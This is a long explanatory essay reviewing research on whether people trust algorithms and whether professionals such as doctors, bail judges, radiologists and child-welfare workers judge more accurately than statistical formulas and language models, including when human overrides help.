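Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can put people off using it, even if it makes fewer than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked participants to choose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This included people who had seen it outperform the human. A medical system's reputation may therefore not fully recover from a few visible errors, even if its overall record is good.

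In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust a model's forecasts, which made them much more willing to use it. How far they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so participants seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. This helps explain why people find a human in the loop so reassuring. It also means that an organisation might win acceptance by offering a right to intervene that changes almost nothing. But the participants were making forecasts themselves, so they resembled doctors using a tool more than patients affected by its output.

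In other experiments, people preferred algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then revised their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and predicting how popular songs would be. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

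Several features of Logg's experiments made algorithmic advice easier to accept. Participants kept the final say, hadn't watched the algorithm fail, and had little at stake personally. A patient awaiting a diagnosis, by contrast, usually can't revise the answer and has to live with the consequences. The type of task matters too, since estimating a person's weight has a correct answer and requires no empathy. But Logg and colleagues also found a preference for algorithms in predicting romantic attraction, which most people would call subjective. That result doesn't fit well with Castelo's, so the type of task cannot be the whole explanation.

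### What happens when the doctor uses AI

If people mainly fear losing the human, they should be comfortable with a doctor who uses AI as an aid. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of cancer patients and found broad support for using AI this way. In the nine studies that asked, most patients preferred a doctor using AI to a doctor alone or AI alone. Patients' trust often came more from the doctor's endorsement than from the AI itself.

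The general public can react very differently. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust in and Intention to Seek Help* (Chen and Cui, 2025), 1,762 US adults read a description of a doctor with average experience and said whether they would see that doctor for moderate symptoms. The description either did not mention AI, said the doctor did not use it, or said the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" moderately or extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to see the doctor was 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.63 when it said the doctor did not use AI, 0.34 for moderate use, and 0.30 for extensive use.

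The small difference between moderate and extensive use suggests that respondents reacted mostly to the mention of AI. The effect held across age, sex, education and political party, though it was weaker among people who often used AI themselves. But the description gave no reason to expect AI to improve the diagnosis, and its only example was a general-purpose chatbot. Some respondents may have pictured a doctor who didn't know what to do typing their symptoms into ChatGPT. They might react differently to a specialised tool with a good record.

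Trust also depends on how the doctor uses the tool. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, had 489 people in Germany imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. A second experiment with 570 people repeated this result and varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor considered it alongside the images, but not if the doctor had first assessed the images independently.

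Participants explained that wrong AI output might influence the doctor. They seem to have wanted an independent second opinion, which a doctor who has already seen the machine's answer cannot fully give. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) also found that order mattered. In its online poll, 27% most trusted a doctor who made a diagnosis and then checked it with AI, while 8% most trusted the reverse order.

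Most Americans want doctors to disclose their use of AI, but these findings suggest that a doctor who does may lose patients to one who doesn't. Not everyone wants to know. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient said of his doctor's software, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor who explains how the AI fits into the diagnosis may lose less trust than one who simply mentions it, although Schaffernak's participants only read about consultations.

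### AI that reasons like a person

People may value a human partly because humans reason in a familiar way. In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) described three equally accurate kinds of AI to 150 US adults. The first did not explain how it reached its answers. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained itself, and it reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person.

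A clear majority preferred the human-like system in five of 16 situations, including advising on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical resources, deciding bail and choosing military targets. For fraud alerts and software faults, participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning. Bigman and Gray and Castelo and colleagues found a similar pattern, but here every option was a machine. People's resistance to AI in moral decisions may therefore depend partly on how it reasons and whether they can follow that reasoning.

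The descriptions favoured the human-like system, though, since few people would object to an AI that reasons like someone "thoughtful" and "informed". The study also had no human option, so it can't show whether people would accept such an AI in place of a doctor or judge. Human reasoning also has faults. A system that closely copied a doctor's reasoning might miss what the doctor misses, which would make it less useful as a check on the doctor.

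### Choices on paper and choices in life

Most of these experiments asked about imaginary decisions, and Bracic and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in practice. Their respondents were told facts about each visit that real patients rarely learn, such as how accurate the system is and who has certified it. Lower trust also may not change what people do. Schaffernak and colleagues found that when the AI suggested a diagnosis, trust fell but willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not fall significantly. But Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use medical AI in real as well as hypothetical choices, so they are not simply giving researchers the answer that sounds respectable.

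People's choices also depend on how much they have to pay and how long they have to wait to see a human. Bracic and colleagues kept the price of every visit the same, and Longoni and colleagues varied it between $20 and $60. Neither conjoint experiment made people wait longer to see the human. Some patients already ask a chatbot because they can't get an appointment soon enough, and in places with few doctors the alternative to an AI diagnosis may be no diagnosis. A person who would choose the visit with a clinician when both options are available tomorrow might choose differently if the clinician had no appointments for three months.

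## Do professionals still judge more accurately than automated systems?

In predictions made from recorded data, professionals have mostly been no more accurate than automated systems. Psychologists began testing this long before modern AI. Many people who want a human to decide still expect the human to be right more often.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the available information and forms a view, while in statistical prediction someone puts the information into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well.

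A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of new students at the University of Minnesota. Counsellors interviewed the students and read their files before making predictions. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. The counsellors had both of those numbers and much more information, but their predictions were no more accurate than the clerk's.

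Grove's *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) concludes that Meehl's early verdict in favour of statistics over professional judgement has held up. It also credits Meehl with showing that choosing between the two was a real problem, which some psychologists had considered artificial. Far more evidence was available by 1996, when Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* counted 136 studies and found that formulas almost always equalled or beat professionals.

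Formulas had a modest advantage over professionals. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula when it costs less than a professional's time.

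Experience made little difference to the result. Professionals also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting a person makes a judgement accurate. An interviewer may learn something important, but may also give too much weight to a confident manner.

### Why simple formulas won

A formula weighs each piece of information the same way every time. A parole officer may believe that previous convictions matter more than age, and still let one striking detail dominate a case. The same officer might judge the same file differently on another day, and a colleague might disagree with both judgements.

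Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the term "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They asked underwriters at one insurance company to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

Noise matters because it adds to error even when the mistakes cancel out on average. For numerical estimates, the relationship is:

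average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, and noise is how widely they scatter, measured by their standard deviation. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date. A judge's estimates for such cases average 30% but have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the average squared error is 15², or 225. A formula that always gives 40% is off by 10 points every time, so its average squared error is 10², or 100, less than half the judge's.

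In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he built an equation that predicted that psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' true diagnoses. The equation was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. It contained no medical knowledge that the psychologist lacked, so the improvement must have come from applying the psychologist's approach more consistently.

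However, a consistent formula also repeats its errors. If it gives too much weight to an old conviction, it does so for everyone who has one, whereas 50 parole officers at least make different mistakes. These studies also don't show that professionals are unnecessary. People tend to be better at collecting information than at combining it, and many formulas depend on observations that a professional made. Sarbin's clerk could ignore the interviews, but a formula that uses a doctor's note about a patient's breathing needs a doctor to listen to the patient's chest.

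### Judges and bail in New York

Bail is one of the few high-stakes decisions in which researchers have compared many real judgements with those of a modern algorithm. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on predicting what the defendant would do if released, and court records later show what many defendants did.

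Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so the study used this as its main outcome.

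Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a rule that jailed the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest and released the rest. The rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with the same amount of crime. Crime in this analysis mostly means missed court appearances. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released did not appear in court.

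These gains are simulated. The algorithm was not used to release any defendants, and judges who received its predictions might have ignored them. The simulation also has a problem that affects almost all such comparisons.

### The problem of selective labels

Researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. This is called the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") exist.

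Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and record. The judge releases one, whose family comes to court and promises to bring him back, and jails the other, who threatens a witness in the courtroom. The data include neither the promise nor the threat. An algorithm trained on the first man's case will therefore rate the second as equally safe, and a researcher who relies on that prediction will conclude that the judge jailed the second man unnecessarily.

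The difficulty arises only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, because nobody knows what would have happened if that person had been released. If the algorithm would instead jail someone whom the judge released, the outcome is in the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing strict and lenient judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk. A judge really did release the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known. If fewer of them missed court than the strict judges' 80, the algorithm's ranking was a better guide to which ten more defendants to jail than the strict judges' own decisions.

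This comparison supports the claim that an algorithm could better choose which extra people to jail. It provides less evidence about people whom even the lenient judges jailed. To estimate how many of these people a city could release, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make an assumption about how they would have behaved. They then checked how much riskier these people would need to be than their records suggested before the gains disappeared. The estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail therefore rests on weaker evidence than the finding about lenient and strict judges.

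Judges may also have had aims that were left out of the algorithm. A judge who releases a risky defendant may be thinking of the defendant's children, or may care more about violence than missed appointments. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several such possibilities and found that their rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A rule designed to imitate the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges. This matches Goldberg's result and suggests that some of the judges' errors were noise.

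Later research on New York supports a more cautious conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan counted a judge's pattern of releases as a mistake only if neither the judge's preferences nor information missing from the data could explain it. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports his estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. The other judges may have made mistakes too, but the estimate does not show that most judges predict badly. Other economists estimated that a sophisticated algorithm would discriminate against Black defendants in New York even without data on race. Whether an algorithm reduces racial disparities thus depends partly on how researchers design it and what they count as a disparity.

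### Doctors and language models

The formulas Meehl studied used a few numbers, and the bail algorithm used a table of data. Large language models can read doctors' notes, so researchers can now compare software with doctors on something closer to a whole diagnosis.

The most dramatic results come from written case puzzles. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the software started with a brief description, asked questions and ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the published one. Microsoft's system, which ran OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors from the US and UK averaged 20%.

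That gap is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusually hard, and the doctors were generalists who had to work without colleagues, reference books or online searches. In a real clinic, most of them would have looked something up or referred the patient to a specialist. Each case also had a known answer, and whoever wrote it up had already left out much of the irrelevant detail.

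*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the software had to gather information from people. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios held typed conversations with AMIE, a Google system, or one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE diagnosed the conditions more accurately than the doctors, and specialists who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, doctors seldom take a history by typing, and nobody could examine the patient.

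Real hospital records are a harder test because they contain gaps, repetition and irrelevant detail. In 2024, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested earlier, openly available models on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed the conditions less accurately than doctors did, and their answers could change when the same information came in a different order.

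A year later, a stronger model did better than doctors on real records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 model and two doctors on the records of nearly 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave each the text available at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor saw them, and when the hospital admitted them. Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model.

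At the first assessment, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while each of the two doctors did so in roughly half. The gap narrowed as more information became available. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and newer models are considerably more capable, so they may do better with the same records.

Still, this was a small study in one hospital. The two doctors specialised in internal medicine, so emergency doctors might have done better at the earliest stage. The two also read the file without seeing the patient, so they, like the model, lacked some of the information doctors normally use. Nurses and doctors had written that file, choosing what to ask and what to record. Like the older formulas, the model did well at combining information that people had collected.

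Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job in an emergency department. A doctor who suspects either a heart attack or indigestion can order an ECG before knowing which it is. A model that diagnoses more accurately than doctors may still be worse than they are at deciding who can safely go home. Trials with real patients could settle this, but doctors usually use the software in these trials, so the results measure the two together instead of comparing them.

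### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A diagnosis of appendicitis can usually be checked against what a surgeon finds, but many professional decisions can be checked only against what other professionals think.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, collected 349 outpatient cases from 62 hospitals and chose 60 of them to compare 16 language models with 60 practising physicians. Five senior experts scored the anonymous reports on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment. A high score shows that the experts approved of the report, but not that the patient would have recovered, and a model could earn one by writing in the way that senior practitioners expect. Xie and colleagues say that such systems still need physician oversight and testing on future patients.

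The problem is sharper in law, because judges disagree about what good judging is. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The experiment varied, from judge to judge, how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier ruling (a precedent). The defendant's legally irrelevant personal qualities influenced the judges, while the precedent made little difference.

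Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did the opposite of what the judges had done, following the precedent and ignoring how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. In other researchers' tests with different legal scenarios, models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far stricter than people.

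If a judge's task is to apply the law equally, the judges made the mistake. A defendant with an unattractive life story has the same right to a correct ruling as one with a moving story, and could reasonably complain if personality decided the appeal. Posner and Saran argue instead that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a human judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their passage in an article about the study.

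They also argue that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like a student, unless students judge better than professionals. This argument is weak because it depends on experience having improved the judges' decisions on this point, when experience might also have taught them to trust their sympathies. Grove and colleagues found that experience did little to help professionals compete with a formula, although those studies, unlike this one, had outcomes to check the predictions against.

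A second experiment makes it harder to attribute every departure from the law to wisdom. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident and then resolve the case. Some judges decided the case as if sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others decided it as if in South Dakota, where a looser standard asks the judge to weigh several connections. Klerman and Spamann report that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. This time, sympathy for one side had no detectable effect.

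In a repeat of this experiment, language models applied the law correctly every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Eric Posner's April 2026 lecture, adds that the human judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Those errors are difficult to see as mercy. In Wyoming, where the rule was clear, the models were more accurate in the ordinary sense. The comparison is less certain in South Dakota, where the law was a standard that left room for judgement, because a judge who weighs the connections differently from the researchers hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

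Both experiments with human judges were small. The first divided 32 people among four versions of the case and the second divided 61 among eight, so each version had about eight judges. Only a large effect would show up reliably, so the failure to detect sympathy in the car accident case doesn't prove it was absent.

Posner suggests that the models are strict because they learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasons that judges publish. Judges may have had other motives they did not write down. If so, a model could reproduce the published reasoning very well and still decide cases differently from the judges who wrote it.

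Language models are not always consistent either. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes research that put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including 100 questions about how to interpret legal texts. The answers changed over time and seemed arbitrary. The models in Posner's experiments may have been consistent because the legal materials pointed clearly to one answer. If a court relied on a model for harder questions, its decisions might vary with the version of the software instead of with the judge.

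### What an average leaves out

A system can be highly accurate on average and still fail on all the cases that matter most, if those cases are rare. For example, if six of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, software that called every scan normal would be right 99.4% of the time but would find no cancers.

Language models don't always fail on rare diseases. The cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included many, but medical literature describes these diseases at length and the models may have learned from it. An unusual combination of common problems could be harder, since nobody may have written about it. Test sets contain few such patients, so it's hard to know whether the software or the doctor handles them better. Professionals can sometimes see things in a case that the system can't, which is a separate matter from their average score.

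Accuracy also depends on time and place. Kleinberg and colleagues used arrests from before 2014. In 2020, New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so judges released people they would once have held. An algorithm trained on the earlier records would have learned from fewer outcomes for people like them. Similarly, if a court starts texting people reminders of their hearings, fewer will miss them, and an algorithm trained on records from before the reminders will rate too many defendants as high risk. Judges can also be slow to adjust, but they are at least told when the law changes.

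Gaps in records vary between patients. A gap may mean that a patient never had a test, or that another hospital did the test and kept the result. Someone who rarely sees a doctor tends to have a thinner file than someone who goes every month. A system could therefore do well on average but worse for people with little access to care. Doctors don't automatically have the advantage when information is scarce. In the Boston comparison, o1's lead over the two doctors was largest at the first assessment, when little information was available, though neither o1 nor the doctors could ask the patient questions to fill the gaps.

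Finally, average accuracy gives every error the same weight. Two systems could each make 20 errors in the same 1,000 scans, six of which show cancer. If the first misses one cancer and raises 19 false alarms, while the second misses all six and raises 14, both are 98% accurate. Patients would still prefer the first because it finds five of the six cancers.

How cautious a decision-maker should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. In a simple model, it makes sense to recall a woman for more tests when

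probability of cancer > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed cancer)

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, a radiologist should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. Two radiologists who agree that a woman has a 3% chance of cancer could therefore make different decisions without either of them misreading the scan. Similarly, New York City could use one set of predictions about defendants either to reduce missed court appearances by up to a quarter or to jail up to two-fifths fewer people. Better predictions make both options possible, but the city still has to decide how many missed hearings it would accept to keep one more person out of jail.

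## What do professionals know that the system does not?

Professionals sometimes know a fact about a case that the system has no data on, and one such fact can overturn a good prediction. Paul Meehl, whose comparison of professionals and formulas mostly favoured the formulas, gave the classic example. An equation predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The equation does not account for broken legs, so any sensible person would abandon its prediction.

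Most facts should not have this effect. A 90% chance that the professor goes means odds of nine to one. To make staying home more likely than going, a new fact has to be more than nine times as common among similar people who stay home as among those who go. A broken leg easily is, but looking tired at lunch probably isn't, though it may seem just as important to the colleague who noticed it.

Suppose the equation makes 1,000 predictions like this and gets 900 right. Five of its 100 mistakes involve a broken leg. A colleague who overrides only those five raises the total to 905. Now suppose the colleague also overrides 40 other predictions because of tiredness, a bad mood or a cloudy sky, none of which affects the outcome. The equation would have been right about 36 of those and wrong about four. The colleague therefore corrects nine mistakes in all but makes 36 new ones, and finishes with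 873 correct predictions. With an equation this accurate, four in every nine overrides would have to involve a real broken leg for the colleague to break even.

People who want professionals to have the power to override an algorithm usually have real exceptions in mind. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for allowing overrides: errors in the data, and unusual facts that make the algorithm unreliable in a particular case. Both certainly occur, but professionals may not be able to recognise them, and researchers have tested whether they can using records of real overrides.

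### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns a pretrial officer had raised. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

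A judge may override the algorithm without disagreeing with its predictions. A lenient judge may accept its ranking of defendants but release more of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

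This comparison had the selective labels problem because some of those people had been in jail. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% figure is fairly secure, since it changed little when the researchers varied their assumptions or counted only violent crime. The 69% figure is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 95%.

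About one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the cases was a good predictor of their performance in the second half. To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. The better group included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members may not have beaten the algorithm.

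The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the information it used, such as age and criminal record, in almost the same way. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group someone was in, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The judges differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with factors that did predict it, such as a charge of violence against an adult. When the researchers asked judges what they considered in setting money bail, the weaker group put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better group put more on mental health, substance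 abuse and financial resources.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate hardly moved after such cases. Elections can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the extra caution made little difference to misconduct.

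*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence about what the better judges noticed as suggestive, because the sample of 62 is small. The judges also had little chance to learn anything in person, because they usually made up their minds from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants properly might find more real exceptions or more imaginary ones.

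### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers do meet the people they choose, or at least deal with them more directly, but their decisions to overrule a test seem no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, the more often they appeared to overrule the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average.

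In an earlier draft, Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed, and estimated that the test increased this by about 15%. They concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased, not because they were better informed. But a manager could reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three. The comparison also used managers' overall records, so a manager who made too many exceptions may still have been right about a few of them.

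### When the score itself is wrong

Professionals have done better when the system's facts were wrong and they could see the right ones. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score calls to its child-welfare hotline. A worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate the family.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some information about families' previous contact with child welfare, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the faulty scores. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, notes that the workers could look up the correct history in the county's data systems.

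A worker who had just read a family's file could notice that the score didn't fit it without knowing that the software was faulty. That is much easier than guessing a stranger's behaviour from a missing telephone number. If the fault had been in the county's own records, the workers would have read the same wrong history that the tool used, and would probably have had no reason to object.

The workers may also have made the tool's decisions fairer. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased without intervention, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken decisions.

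The workers could have narrowed the racial gap by judging risk more accurately, correcting scores that overstated the danger to Black children, or by investigating fewer Black families whatever the danger. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what happened to the children, but the county learns much less about a family it never visits. Someone who thinks that past discrimination has distorted the county's records may also doubt that later contact with the authorities measures risk fairly.

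People do not always make an algorithm's decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes similarly mixed results in the courts. Judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities. In Virginia, judges often didn't follow a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

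### What a patient's history adds for radiologists

An X-ray can look the same in patients with different illnesses. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if they don't. A system that has only the image can't make this distinction.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much radiologists benefit from patient information that the AI does not have. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw either the image alone or the image with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI used only the image. Most of the medical conditions they assessed have no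 definitive test, so the researchers compared the readings with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The clinical history brought radiologists' estimates closer to the specialists' verdicts, but the average gap shrank by only 4%, or less than one percentage point. The specialists had seen the history too, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement between people with the same information. The history must matter far more than average for the occasional patient whose image is ambiguous.

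The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, which helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but made their readings worse when it was unsure. Seeing the predictions also made their readings worse when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

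Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. In the statistical model that best fitted their behaviour, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own had a weight of 0.88, where 1 means taking the evidence at full strength.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist slightly suspicious, and the AI detects the same shadow and gives a 40% chance of disease. The radiologist becomes more suspicious, even though their own judgement already reflected most of what the AI detected. Someone who underrates the AI but doesn't count evidence twice should still benefit from it at least slightly. Double counting explains how the AI's advice could make some readings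 worse.

These mistakes affect who should read which scans. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They took into account the AI's confidence, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 per patient) and the harm from a missed diagnosis. For cloudy patches on the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if the harm from a missed diagnosis is valued at less than $100. If that harm is valued highly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would produce fewer costly errors than leaving every scan to radiologists, and could save nearly $5 of their time per patient.

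Agarwal and colleagues found that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, although that combination was by far the most popular choice in the Quinnipiac University poll. They also found that many more cases should go to the radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own assessments. Training might therefore change the result, since it depends on how radiologists currently use the predictions. A newer tool might also lead to a different division of cases, because the study considered one condition at a time and used a 2019 system that gave probabilities without explanation.

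### Where judgement is likely to help

Overrides are most likely to help when the professional has relevant information that the system lacks. The Allegheny workers had the correct family history, and Agarwal's radiologists had the patient's notes. But this advantage can disappear when a system can use the same records. Privacy rules and the work of checking notes by hand made clinical histories hard to use for training image software, but the language model in the Boston emergency study read the same notes as the doctors. Professionals are more likely to keep an advantage in things nobody has written down, such as a patient's hesitation before answering a question.

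Feedback should matter too, because people who never find out that they were wrong have little reason to change their minds. Bail judges get uneven feedback. A released defendant who commits a crime may be back in court within weeks, often in front of a different judge, while a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble never comes to anyone's attention. This may be why experience did not make judges better at overriding the algorithm. The argument is plausible but largely untested here, because none of the studies described gave feedback to some professionals and withheld it from others, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the effect of feedback to future research.

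Professionals also have to ignore irrelevant facts, which is difficult when those facts are vivid. The weaker bail judges had much the same reports as the better ones, and extra information seems to have made their decisions worse. An organisation that gives its staff more details about each case may therefore get worse overrides unless it also teaches them which details to disregard.

Few professions meet all of these conditions. Radiologists probably come closest when they have the patient's history and later learn the result of a biopsy or operation. A radiologist who reads scans remotely for a company may never learn the result. Emergency doctors can learn a great deal that isn't in the records by examining and questioning a patient, but they may not find out what happened to a patient they sent home. Child-welfare screeners can check the family's file and talk to the caller, but they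 hear little about families the county doesn't investigate.
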